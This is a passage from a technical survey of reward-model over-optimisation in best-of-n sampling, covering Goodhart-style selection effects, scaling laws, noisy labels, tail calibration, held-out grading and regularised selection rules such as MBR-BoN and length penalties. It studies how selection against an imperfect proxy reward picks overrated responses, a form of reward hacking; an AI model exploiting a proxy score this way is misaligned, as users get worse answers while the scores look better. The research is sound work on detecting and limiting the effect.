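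On the programming problems, the same rule reduced the gap for the 8B judge from 0.378 to 0.227. It raised the gap for the 1.7B judge from 0.588 to 0.637, because that model's own solutions were mostly wrong. The rule therefore works only if the judge can do the task and can compare the answer with its own. Zhou leaves open how a judge could commit itself in advance on tasks with no single correct answer, such as writing an essay or giving advice.

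## Why picking the highest score can lower quality

As Zhou's judge chose from more programs, its confidence in its choices rose, but the chosen programs hardly got better. This can happen with any imperfect scorer, because taking the highest score favours responses the scorer overrates as well as good ones. Whether quality rises, levels off or falls as n grows depends on the kind of errors the scorer makes, as two invented scorers show.

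### Errors that only waste selection

Suppose the quality of the reference model's responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first scorer adds an independent error with the same distribution. Half of the variance of the scores then comes from quality and half from error, and the expected quality of a response with score s is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}=\frac{s}{2}.$$

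So half of the winner's score is real and half is luck. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses this identity to describe the mildest form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

The winner's expected score grows with n, so its expected quality grows too. With 16 candidates, the winner has an expected score of 2.50 and an expected quality of 1.25, whereas a perfect scorer would achieve an expected quality of 1.77. With 128 candidates, these figures rise to 3.67, 1.83 and 2.59. Scoring errors lose about 29% of the possible gain in quality at every n.

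### One bad response in a hundred

The second scorer rates 99 responses out of 100 perfectly. It gives the remaining one the highest score of all, although its quality is −5. It might be a confidently worded answer that is dangerously wrong. The chance that n candidates include no such response is 0.99ⁿ, and in that case best-of-n returns the candidate that really is best. If m_n is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, the expected quality is

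$$0.99^n\,m_n-5\,(1-0.99^n).$$

| n | Chance that a bad response wins | Expected quality, second scorer | Expected quality, first scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.76 | 1.25 |
| 32 | 28% | 0.13 | 1.46 |
| 128 | 72% | −2.9 | 1.83 |

With the second scorer, quality peaks at n = 8, and at n = 128 it is far below that of a single random sample. The winner's score keeps rising as n grows, so someone who looked only at the scores would not notice the decline in quality.

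The second scorer ranks two random responses correctly about 98% of the time, and the first only 75%. Benchmarks for reward models usually report this kind of accuracy, but here the scorer with the higher accuracy does much worse at large n. Accuracy over all pairs mostly reflects ordinary responses, whereas best-of-n with a large n depends on the few responses ranked highest.

Even if the overrated responses were of average quality (0), expected quality would still peak at about 1.5 near n = 24, fall to 0.72 at n = 128, and then approach 0, the expected quality of a random draw, as n increased further.

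### The shape of the upper tail

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse the general case. Let u again be a response's place in the score order, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top, and let Q(u) be the average quality of responses at that place. The expected quality of best-of-n, and the change from adding one more candidate, are

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du,\qquad V(n+1)-V(n)=\int_0^1 u^n(1-u)\,dQ(u).$$

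The first formula averages Q with the weights n·uⁿ⁻¹ by which best-of-n changes each response's probability. In the second, the extra candidate changes the result only if it scores higher than the first n. The factor uⁿ(1−u) is the chance that the best of the first n ranks below u and the new one ranks above it, which peaks at u = n/(n+1). The effect of adding a seventeenth candidate therefore depends mainly on whether quality is still rising around the top 6% of the ranking, and the effect of adding a 129th depends mainly on whether it is still rising around the top 0.8%.

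If Q rises all the way to the top, adding candidates never lowers expected quality. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V also has at most one peak, and the shape of Q determines the n at which adding candidates starts to lower expected quality. A flaw in the top thousandth of responses has little effect at n = 16, because the winner comes from that thousandth only 1.6% of the time. At n = 1,000, the winner comes from it 63% of the time.

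Whether Q eventually falls as n grows depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose the errors are independent of quality and quality has an upper limit. With normal errors, the winner's quality approaches that limit as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose large values are more common, it levels off above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, such as Student's t errors, it eventually returns to the average.

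An extreme score can come from high quality or a large error. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, an error of 5 is about 245 times as likely as an error of 6, so an extreme score is much more likely to come from a better response with the smaller error. Under a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, an error of 5 is only about 1.9 times as likely as an error of 6, and an error of 50 is barely more likely than one of 51, so extreme scores carry almost no information about quality.

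Normally distributed errors can also lower quality if they are larger for bad responses than for good ones, because the highest scores then come mostly from bad responses. In such simulations by Gui, Shao and colleagues, best-of-n did worse than random selection, and in one failing case the scorer's ranking accuracy was still 82.8%. This pattern seems plausible for real scorers, since strange, bad responses are often unlike anything in the training data.

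### Scaling laws

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of over-optimisation in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used the proxies to select responses and the gold model to score the selected responses.

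As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log n-\tfrac{n-1}{n}}.$$

This law, chosen using values of n up to 1,000, correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The formula for d can overstate the true divergence, but d is used here only as a function of n, so the law still holds in terms of n.

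The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β) above its starting value, and falls back to that starting value at twice that distance. For example, if the gold score peaked at n = 16, it would return to its starting value at about n = 4,200.

The term αd resembles the result for normal errors, where quality grows roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which its scores no longer track quality. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection because its responses were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

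In one of the paper's examples, a riddle asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 candidates, a proxy of 12 million parameters selected "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it selected a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The gold model is also imperfect, since it scored an answer about potholes at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The law therefore describes how a small reward model departs from a larger one, and doesn't capture errors that the two share.

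#### How much preference data selection can use

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clear law. They model the qualities of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A selector that knows only the results of M comparisons, and may move the output by at most K nats, can improve average quality by no more than

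$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where p is the share of responses in the data that are relevant to a new prompt. The bound on K explains the square root in the older law. The bound on M holds because M comparisons cover at most 2M different responses, and even the best of that many draws is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean.

The practical advice is to let K grow with log M, so a team with more comparisons can use a larger n. The rule doesn't give a value for n because p is unknown. The bound limits only what the best possible selector could achieve, so it doesn't describe the decline.

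To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For each proxy, they found the best n up to 8,192 and recorded the gold score at that n. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, which is practically the same. With the larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better, but the margin was still small. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse in every setting.

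Either form implies steeply diminishing returns. Increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a factor of 500, raises √log M by only 40%.

### Noisy labels

Real annotators disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, while the gold models in the main experiments above labelled every pair consistently. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of such noise. In that study, 13 simulated annotators, built from OpenAI's language models, compared pairs of responses from a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B. Dubois and colleagues then reversed 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels at random, trained a reward model on each version and used each model for best-of-n.

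Without added noise, the win rate kept rising with n. The smallest noise level at which it eventually fell was 25%. In a separate discussion of computing costs, Dubois and colleagues put the best n at around 16.

Reversing labels at random doesn't favour any kind of response, so with unlimited data the reward model would learn the same ranking as it would from correct labels. With about 10,000 comparisons, it probably fits some of the noise in the labels and overrates a few responses, and a large n makes selecting one of them more likely. If so, more data should help even when the labels are noisy. In Aouad and colleagues' results, the peak still rose with M when about a third of the labels were wrong, which is consistent with this explanation.

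Noise of 25% is not extreme, since a single human annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 66% of the time. The win rate also rose and then fell when the reward models were trained on human labels and people were the judges.

However, the win rate did not decline when a single GPT-4 prompt was used for both the training labels and the final judgements, and best-of-1024 looked much better than it did with people. GPT-4 was very consistent, and the reward model was trained to predict the same judge that later graded the outputs. Such an experiment can therefore fail to show over-optimisation that people would notice.

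### Tail calibration as a warning sign

The curve Q suggests checking before deployment whether the top-ranked responses are better than average. Gui, Shao and colleagues call this difference in quality the tail excess, and measured it for 13 reward models on five sets of tasks with checkable answers. For each prompt, they used 32 responses and took the four with the highest scores. The tail excess is then the share of these four that are correct minus the share of all 32 that are correct.

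It was negative in only 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, and all six involved writing programs. For Eurus-RM-7B, which supplied the gold scores in the AlpacaFarm and hh-rlhf test bed, accuracy on these programs peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. Selecting with three other reward models lowered accuracy from the start. Compared with a random choice, accuracy at n = 32 was 16.5 points lower with Starling-7B, 17.1 points lower with InternLM2-7B and 7.6 points lower with Nemotron-340B. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, so a reward model's size alone doesn't prevent these losses.

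Over-optimisation was uncommon in these tests, at least up to n = 32. In another experiment, with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, Gui, Shao and colleagues found no statistically clear decline in accuracy when the reward model received both the question and the answer. When they gave the Tulu 3 8B reward model only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 6 points. But replacing the question with a placeholder caused no clear decline, so the altered input format probably contributed to the fall.

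They also measured the tail excess on half of the prompts, used it to choose a limit on n, and tested that limit on the other half. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points compared with n = 32. The average gain over all 65 combinations was 0.85 points, because most needed no limit.

Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted where a limit would help almost as well as the tail excess did. They scored 0.972 and 0.983 respectively, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the difference could easily be chance. A measure based only on the spread of the top scores did worse than chance, at 0.355, so the check requires labelled outcomes. These are easy to get for programs but hard to get for advice or essays. The check also can't rule out a decline at values of n larger than the number of responses tested.

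### Evaluating the winner with held-out scores

Over-optimisation is easy to miss if the same score is used to pick the winner and to measure its quality. A judge may grade the same response differently on different calls, and the winner tends to be a response that got a lucky grade. If 16 candidates are equally good and their grades have a standard deviation of 1, the highest grade is on average 1.77 above the true value.

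Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, avoid this bias by grading every candidate several times and never using the same grade both to select and to evaluate. With three grades per candidate:

1. Pick the winner by the average of its first two grades, and record its third.
2. Repeat this twice, holding out the first grade and then the second.
3. Average the three recorded grades.

The result is an unbiased estimate for a selector that uses two grades per candidate. Shah and Li prove that no calculation on the same three grades can give an estimate for a selector that uses all three and be unbiased for every distribution of the grades. Grading the winner once more after selecting it with all three grades solves this problem.

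In a simulation with eight candidates, true values lay between 0.2 and 0.8, and each grade had noise with a standard deviation of 0.6. When one grade both selected the winner and estimated its value, the typical error was 0.845, which is larger than the range of true values. With four grades per candidate, holding some out to evaluate the winner reduced the typical error to 0.240. Reusing the averaged grades for both steps can be better when a small typical error matters more than avoiding bias. With 16 grades for each of eight candidates, reuse gave a smaller error than holding grades out in all three cases that Shah and Li tested.

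Held-out grades correct only for errors that change from one call to the next. In the example with one bad response in a hundred, the scorer would give that response the top score every time, so the held-out grades would be very high even as real quality fell to −2.9. A reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so scoring it again provides no new grade to hold out. Detecting a persistent error requires a different evaluator, such as people or a test that runs the program.

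### Scorers that are not reward models

The formula for V(n) holds for any scorer that rates each candidate separately, including confidence measures, likelihood ratios, small classifiers and judges that give grades. Picking the highest score from any of them can therefore lower quality if the highest scores go to the wrong responses. But the measurements in this section come almost entirely from reward models, so most of what follows is inference.

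There is some direct evidence that picking the answer with the highest confidence score can lower quality. Ontalvilla and colleagues found that self-certainty's accuracy dropped at large n with Llama but not with Qwen. The drop looks like over-optimisation.

The evidence on likelihood ratios comes from training rather than best-of-n selection. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that, with DPO and similar methods, win rates judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as training moved the model further from its starting point. The win rates followed the law that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β log d). Avoiding a separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent over-optimisation in training. Best-of-n with the implicit reward probably has a similar limit, because a log-ratio can be badly wrong on unfamiliar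 text.

If small trained scorers behave like Gao and colleagues' small proxies, the quality of the selected response should peak at a smaller n than it would with a larger reward model. This may not hold when labels are noisy, because Sun and colleagues' small scorers matched or outperformed a larger reward model when many labels were wrong.

In MBR decoding and voting, a candidate's score depends on the other candidates, so the formula doesn't apply exactly. These methods rarely select an outlier, which removes one cause of declining quality. But their results can still get worse as n grows if the most common answer is wrong.

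Using a judge with coarse grades may partly limit the harm from increasing n. If a tenth of all responses get the top grade and ties are broken at random, then beyond about 30 candidates the winner is almost always a random member of that tenth. Expected quality levels off at the average of that group, and increasing n further neither raises nor lowers it.

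## Penalising distance from the other samples, and length

When best-of-n with a large n returns a bad response, the scorer may have overrated an unusual candidate. A smaller n makes this less likely but also gives up good responses. The alternative is to keep all n candidates and subtract a penalty from the scores of those that look atypical. Jinnai et al. and Ichihara et al. studied several such penalties, mostly on the AlpacaFarm and hh-rlhf test bed. All of them still need a scorer, and these experiments used a proxy reward model.

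### A KL penalty on a single response

RLHF already has a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, so the obvious idea is to apply it to each candidate. Let π_y be a model that always writes response y. The rule then picks the candidate with the highest

$$R(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_y\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is an average over responses drawn from π_y. There is only one such response, and it has probability 1, so the average has the single term log(1/π_ref(y|x)). The rule is therefore

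$$y_{\text{KL}}=\arg\max_{y}\ R(x,y)+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

With β = 0 this is best-of-n, and as β grows it approaches picking the most probable candidate.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, none of which is positive, so a longer response nearly always has a lower total. Ichihara and colleagues measured the correlation between length and probability at −0.88 on AlpacaFarm, −0.85 on Helpfulness and −0.92 on Harmlessness. In practice, the KL penalty therefore mostly penalises length. More probable responses were also not consistently better, since the correlation between probability and the gold score was −0.22, −0.10 and 0.09 on the same three sets.

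The penalty is also a poor measure of how typical a response is, since log-probability is only weakly related to similarity to the other samples. A more basic problem is that the penalty doesn't measure how far selection moves the output. Best-of-128 moves it by at most 3.86 nats. For a question about actors who started on Broadway, Jinnai and colleagues report penalties between 627 and 5,870 nats for 128 sampled responses, with a mean of 1,854. The penalty treats the system as if it would give this exact response every time, whereas the real system draws new candidates for each request. (The figures are also strangely high. If the usual limit of 256 tokens applied, the mean is over seven nats per token, which is a lot for a model's own samples.)

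Jinnai and colleagues add that a few samples don't give a reliable estimate of a KL divergence. That is true in general, but it isn't the problem here, because the log-probability of a single response doesn't need to be estimated.

### Adding the mean similarity

Jinnai and colleagues propose MBR-BoN, which replaces the log-probability with the quantity that MBR decoding maximises:

$$y_{\text{MBR-BoN}}=\arg\max_{y}\ R(x,y)+\beta\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y'}\cos\big(e(y),e(y')\big).$$

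MBR-BoN is best-of-n when β = 0, and it approaches MBR decoding, which uses no reward model, as β → ∞.

The similarity term is a Wasserstein distance in disguise. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where moving probability from y to y′ costs C(y, y′) per unit. Here one distribution has all its probability on the chosen response y, and the other gives each of the n samples a share of 1/n. All the probability starts at y, and exactly 1/n has to arrive at each sample. Only one plan does that, so there is nothing to minimise, and the cost is

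$$W(\pi_y,\hat\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y'}C(y,y').$$

If C is one minus the cosine similarity, then W is one minus the mean similarity. R plus β times the mean similarity then differs from R − βW only by the constant β, so maximising one is the same as maximising the other. MBR-BoN therefore has the same form as the KL rule, but with a distance that takes meaning into account.

Suppose there are four candidates with these rewards and mean similarities (the numbers are invented):

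| Candidate | Reward | Mean similarity | Total at β = 1 | Total at β = 2 | Total at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.40 | **2.40** | 2.80 | 4.00 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.72 | 2.32 | **3.04** | 5.20 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.00 | **5.25** |
| D | 0.9 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.30 | 4.40 |

Best-of-n returns A. B's reward is 0.4 points lower than A's and its similarity is 0.32 higher, so B scores higher than A once β exceeds 0.4/0.32 = 1.25. C's reward is 0.1 points lower than B's and its similarity is 0.03 higher, so C scores highest once β exceeds 0.1/0.03, or about 3.3. D is never selected, because B and C both have higher reward and higher similarity.

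Whether moving from A to B is an improvement depends on why A is unusual. The penalty removes confident nonsense that the reward model overrates but, like MBR decoding, it also removes responses that are unusual because they are better. The similarity term also doesn't help when the reward model overrates something that most of the samples share, such as a flattering tone.

### The length rule

Since the KL penalty favours short responses, Ichihara and colleagues also tried a penalty that works the other way. With |y| for the number of tokens, it picks the candidate with the highest

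$$R(x,y)-\frac{\beta}{|y|}.$$

This penalises short responses. At β = 20, a response of 50 tokens loses 0.4 points, one of 100 tokens loses 0.2, and one of 200 tokens loses 0.1. The penalty therefore matters most when comparing short responses and differs little between long ones.

Ichihara and colleagues derive the formula by rewarding distance from an artificial distribution in which a response's probability is inversely proportional to its length. The derivation absorbs a prompt-dependent factor into β, so the rule is better seen as a simple correction for length than as a consequence of theory.

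### What the stochastic versions protect against

MBR-BoN and the KL rule each pick one candidate. Ichihara and colleagues also define stochastic versions, which choose a probability distribution π over the candidates and draw the response from it. They do so because a body of theory connects regularisation with protection against errors in the reward.

The KL version maximises the same objective as RLHF. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, analyse this kind of objective for reinforcement learning in general. They show that it is equivalent to a game against an imaginary adversary who may lower the reward of each response by an amount ΔR(y), within limits. For the KL penalty the limit is

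$$\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\Delta R(x,y)/\beta}\le 1.$$

The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. The logarithm is concave, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\Delta R}{\beta}-\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]\le\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\,e^{\Delta R/\beta}\right]\le\log\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\Delta R/\beta}\le 0.$$

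Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R-\Delta R]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If R − ΔR is the true reward, its average can't fall below the regularised objective. Maximising that objective therefore maximises the worst case.

Under this limit, the proxy can overrate a response that has probability p under the reference model by at most β·log(1/p). With β = 1, that is 0.7 points for a response with probability 50% and 4.6 points for one with probability 1%. The limit also forces ΔR to average zero or less over the reference model's output, so the proxy can't overrate everything. The rule therefore protects against a proxy that scores typical text about right but rare text much too high.

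This guarantee has limited use for whole responses, because any particular long response has a low probability. At the penalties Jinnai and colleagues report, β = 1 would allow for the proxy overrating an average response by more than 1,800 points. Guarding against errors that large makes the rule nearly ignore the reward.

The Wasserstein version protects against a different kind of error. In Ichihara and colleagues' theorem, the adversary lowers the reward by β·ΔR, where

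$$|\Delta R(x,y)-\Delta R(x,y')|\le C(y,y')\quad\text{for all pairs of candidates.}$$

The assumption is that the proxy makes similar errors on similar responses. Each error is measured relative to the average error over the reference model's samples, so a proxy that overrates every response by the same amount does no harm. The assumption fits a proxy that becomes gradually less reliable as responses become stranger, but not one that gives an extra point for an exclamation mark or misses the word "not", because in those cases two nearly identical texts have very different errors.

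The theorem also needs a correction, because its proof uses a form of the Wasserstein distance that is valid only if the direct distance between two responses is never greater than the total distance through a third. Cosine distance violates this condition. For three embeddings at angles of 0°, 45° and 90°, the direct distance from first to last is 1, but the two distances through the middle embedding are only 0.29 each. The consequences are mild, since the regularised objective is still a lower bound on the worst case, but maximising it may no longer give exactly the best worst case.

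Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the errors of real reward models satisfy either condition, and that the theorems don't directly cover the deterministic rules. The inequality for the KL penalty does hold for any π, including one that always returns the same response, so the deterministic rule loses only the guarantee that it is the best possible choice.

### Win rates against best-of-n

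Ichihara and colleagues chose β separately for each combination of rule, proxy and prompt set, from a grid between 0.0001 and 20. The table gives each rule's win rate against best-of-n, in per cent, again with Eurus-RM-7B as the gold model. Each cell lists the results for AlpacaFarm, Helpfulness and Harmlessness, in that order.

| Proxy | MBR-BoN | Length rule | KL rule | Stochastic Wasserstein | Stochastic KL |
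|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 50.6 / 52.5 / 52.1 | 52.0 / 52.7 / 52.2 | 47.7 / 44.9 / 48.2 | 50.1 / 50.4 / 49.7 | 12.6 / 13.4 / 20.5 |
| SHP-Large | 50.2 / 52.4 / 62.2 | 50.3 / 49.9 / 54.8 | 26.4 / 19.9 / 46.9 | 50.6 / 49.5 / 51.2 | 20.9 / 18.5 / 42.3 |
| SHP-XL | 49.0 / 50.1 / 57.1 | 50.2 / 50.8 / 54.2 | 26.2 / 13.9 / 40.4 | 49.5 / 49.6 / 49.8 | 18.7 / 11.8 / 37.1 |
| PairRM | 50.7 / 50.1 / 50.0 | 50.1 / 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 / 50.0 | 50.0 / 50.0 / 50.0 | 28.0 / 24.3 / 30.4 |
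| RM-Mistral-7B | 49.9 / 49.9 / 49.9 | 50.8 / 50.2 / 51.6 | 48.6 / 50.0 / 47.4 | 50.1 / 50.0 / 49.9 | 4.7 / 1.4 / 5.5 |

MBR-BoN has two large gains, 62.2% and 57.1%, both on Harmlessness with the SHP proxies. Best-of-n does so poorly there with SHP-Large that it is easy to beat. But 62.2% is also more than the 57.4% MBR decoding achieved alone, so adding even this poor reward to the similarity seems to have helped. With RM-Mistral-7B, the most accurate proxy, MBR-BoN gains nothing.

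The length rule wins more than half its comparisons in 12 of the 15 cases, and its lowest win rate is 49.9%. Without the two Harmlessness cases that use SHP proxies, its average gain is 0.8 points, compared with 0.6 for MBR-BoN. With 805 or 1,000 prompts per set, chance could produce a difference of a point or more in any one case, although the noise is smaller where two rules often return the same response. Given the pattern across cases, the length rule probably produces a small real gain, at least as measured by the gold model.

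Jinnai and colleagues found similar results with reward models they trained themselves. They trained one-billion-parameter proxies on 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 comparisons, and used a larger model trained on all 9,600 as the gold model. With limited training data, plain best-of-n got worse beyond 32 candidates. MBR-BoN helped most when n was large and the proxy was weak, but its win rate against best-of-n stayed within about two points of 50%. With 4,000 comparisons, the two methods performed equally well.

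The KL rule never beats best-of-n in the table, and with both SHP proxies it does worse than a random candidate on all three prompt sets. The likely reason is that SHP scores vary too little relative to the penalties. The average SHP score of the selected responses stays between about 0.94 and 0.99 across regularisation strengths. The penalties in the Broadway example have a standard deviation of 1,039, so even the smallest β in the grid, 0.0001, produces differences of about 0.1, which is enough to outweigh the reward. OASST scores vary about forty times as much, and with OASST the rule loses only a few points. Tuning chose the smallest β in all 15 cases, which suggests that the best value was below the grid's range, and perhaps zero.

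The stochastic Wasserstein rule stays between 49.5% and 51.2% everywhere. Its formula suggests this is because tuning mostly chose a small β, which left the rule close to best-of-n, though Ichihara and colleagues call the result robust. The best distribution moves each sample y′'s share of the probability to the candidate y with the highest R(x,y) − βC(y,y′). When β is small, every share goes to the top scorer, as in best-of-n, but when β is large, every share stays where it is and the rule becomes a random draw. A larger β therefore makes the rule approach something worse than MBR decoding, which is what MBR-BoN approaches.

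### Why the stochastic KL rule does so badly

The stochastic KL rule gives the worst results, although it has the best-known guarantee. On AlpacaFarm with OASST it wins 12.6% of comparisons, while a random candidate wins 20.5%. It does worse than random choice in 10 of the 15 cases.

Ichihara and colleagues suggest that the proxy's errors may have exceeded the limits in the theorem. The guarantee would then not apply, but that doesn't explain a result worse than random choice. They also point to the weak relationship between π_ref and the gold score. This is a weakness, but the deterministic KL rule uses the same π_ref and gets 47.7% in the same case.

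Another possible explanation, which is an inference from the published formulas, is that the rule counts π_ref twice. The objective is that of RLHF, so over all possible responses the best distribution is again proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The candidates are already sampled from the reference model, so a response that is twice as likely appears twice as often. Multiplying each candidate's weight by π_ref as well makes that response count four times as much. The correct weights among the n candidates are e^{R/β}, a rule known as soft best-of-n.

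The second weighting can explain why the rule does worse than random choice. Tuning set β to 20, which shrinks differences in reward to almost nothing, while the log-probabilities still differ by hundreds. The draw then nearly always returns the most probable candidate, which tends to be short. With the correct weights and such a large β, the rule would choose almost at random, and its win rate would be about 20%.

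It can't explain the gap to the deterministic rule, though. The logarithm of the weight above is (R + β log π_ref)/β, which is the deterministic rule's score divided by β. At β = 0.0001, even a tiny lead in that score makes a response almost certain to be chosen, so the two rules should return almost the same responses and the stochastic one should also win about 47.7%. Tuning should have found this setting, since it was in the grid. Instead, the stochastic rule did badly at every β that Ichihara and colleagues tried. They speculate that values above 20 might help, but the formula suggests that smaller values should work better.

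Something in the implementation probably went wrong at small β, possibly numerical overflow. Dividing a reward of 3 by 0.0001 and exponentiating gives e^{30,000}, and ordinary floating-point numbers can't go beyond about e^{709}. Whatever the cause, the 12.6% is poor evidence against KL regularisation itself.

### Choosing β

The value of β depends heavily on the units of the reward. For AlpacaFarm, Jinnai and colleagues tuned β to 0.5 with SHP-Large and 20 with OASST, but the two penalties are nearly equal relative to the reward. Going from best-of-n to MBR decoding raises the mean similarity from about 0.75 to 0.82. At β = 0.5, that difference of 0.07 is worth 0.035 points, against a spread of about 0.04 in average SHP-Large scores. At β = 20, it is worth 1.4 points, against a spread of about 1.75 in OASST scores.

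Putting the scores on a common scale first would be simpler. *From Curiosity to Caution* does this for a later penalty, a trained estimate of how atypical a response is. The penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 81.1% at n = 512.

The best β depends on how good the proxy is, as well as on units. When Jinnai and colleagues used SHP-Large as the proxy and treated other reward models as the gold standard, the best β was close to zero for SHP-XL, whose scores have a correlation of 0.66 with SHP-Large's. It was between 0.1 and 1 for OASST and PairRM, where the correlations are 0.29 and 0.20. A team usually doesn't know how well its reward model matches its users' preferences, so it has to tune β.

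Tuning β needs little data. When β was chosen using ten AlpacaFarm prompts, MBR-BoN scored higher than best-of-n with all three proxies, and the chosen β was close to the best one. Trying another β takes almost no extra compute, since the rewards and similarities stay the same and only the sum changes. Ten prompts can still lead to a poor choice of β, and Jinnai and colleagues tested this only after the fact, on one dataset.

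The more important caveat is that these experiments used the gold model both to choose β on the ten prompts and to determine which rule won. Best-of-n has no setting to tune, so this favours the regularised rules a little. It is also unrealistic, because a team that had the gold model could use it to select responses directly. In practice, people would have to judge the responses selected at several values of β. That is feasible for ten prompts, but human judgements are noisier than a reward model's scores, so more prompts might be needed.

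### Whether the gold model prefers longer responses

The length rule's gains could mean that best-of-n picks responses that are too short, or merely that Eurus-RM-7B gives long responses higher scores. Over all responses, the correlation between length and gold score is only 0.11 on AlpacaFarm, 0.07 on Helpfulness and 0.08 on Harmlessness. But the rule mostly chooses among the responses that the proxy scores highest, so the correlation among those matters more. Among the five responses that OASST scores highest, it is 0.27, 0.28 and 0.24 respectively. With OASST as the proxy, the length rule gains between 2.0 and 2.7 points.

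The correlation doesn't always predict the gains. Among the five samples that PairRM scores highest, the correlation is between 0.14 and 0.20, yet the rule gains practically nothing. Ichihara and colleagues suspect that a β of at most 20 was too small for PairRM, whose scores cover a much wider range. With the SHP proxies on Harmlessness, the rule gains more than four points although the correlation is only 0.10 to 0.13, perhaps because the samples these proxies select there are so poor that many changes to the selection would help.

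These results don't show whether the gold model's higher scores for longer answers reflect a bias. A longer answer may contain more of what the user needs, and people often prefer longer answers too. But a length rule tuned against this gold model would show the same gains even if users didn't prefer longer answers. Human comparisons, or a length-corrected win rate like the one in AlpacaEval 2.0, could distinguish these cases. Until someone runs that test, it is safer to assume that the length rule corrects a small mismatch between two reward models.

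The same doubt applies less to MBR-BoN, which has no explicit length term. It still applies to some extent, since Wu and colleagues found that selecting by embedding similarity also tended to favour longer responses.

### Selecting training data for DPO

Jinnai and colleagues also used MBR-BoN to prepare training data. For each prompt, they drew 128 responses and scored them with OASST. They then formed one pair, with the response selected by MBR-BoN or best-of-n as the chosen response and the one with the lowest reward as the rejected response. They trained Mistral 7B SFT β on these pairs with DPO, using 9,690 prompts from AlpacaFarm and 5,000 each from Helpfulness and Harmlessness. They scored the resulting models with Eurus-RM-7B.

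The models trained on MBR-BoN's choices scored higher than those trained on best-of-n's choices. The difference was small on AlpacaFarm, where all these models averaged between roughly 1,305 and 1,335 on the gold model's scale. A model trained on pairs of random responses averaged 1,140, so using the reward to pick the pairs mattered much more there than regularising the choice. The scores varied more on the other two datasets. They ranged from about 1,750 to 2,000 on Helpfulness, compared with 1,557 for random pairs, and from about 500 to 900 on Harmlessness, compared with 433.

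Jinnai and colleagues think the data is better because the chosen responses have higher gold scores and because they are more typical of the model in training, which earlier work found helpful for preference learning. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. GPT-4o graded responses to 300 test prompts from each set, and its grades gave the same overall result. This is useful support because GPT-4o had no part in selecting the data and agreed with Eurus-RM-7B in only 71% of cases on AlpacaFarm and 75% on hh-rlhf.

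## Drawing from the high scorers at random

Most of the penalised rules change the scores and then still return the top candidate. Soft best-of-n leaves the scores alone and draws the returned candidate at random, with better odds for higher scores. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, describe it in three steps:

1. Draw n candidates from the reference model.
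2. Compute the score r of each candidate.
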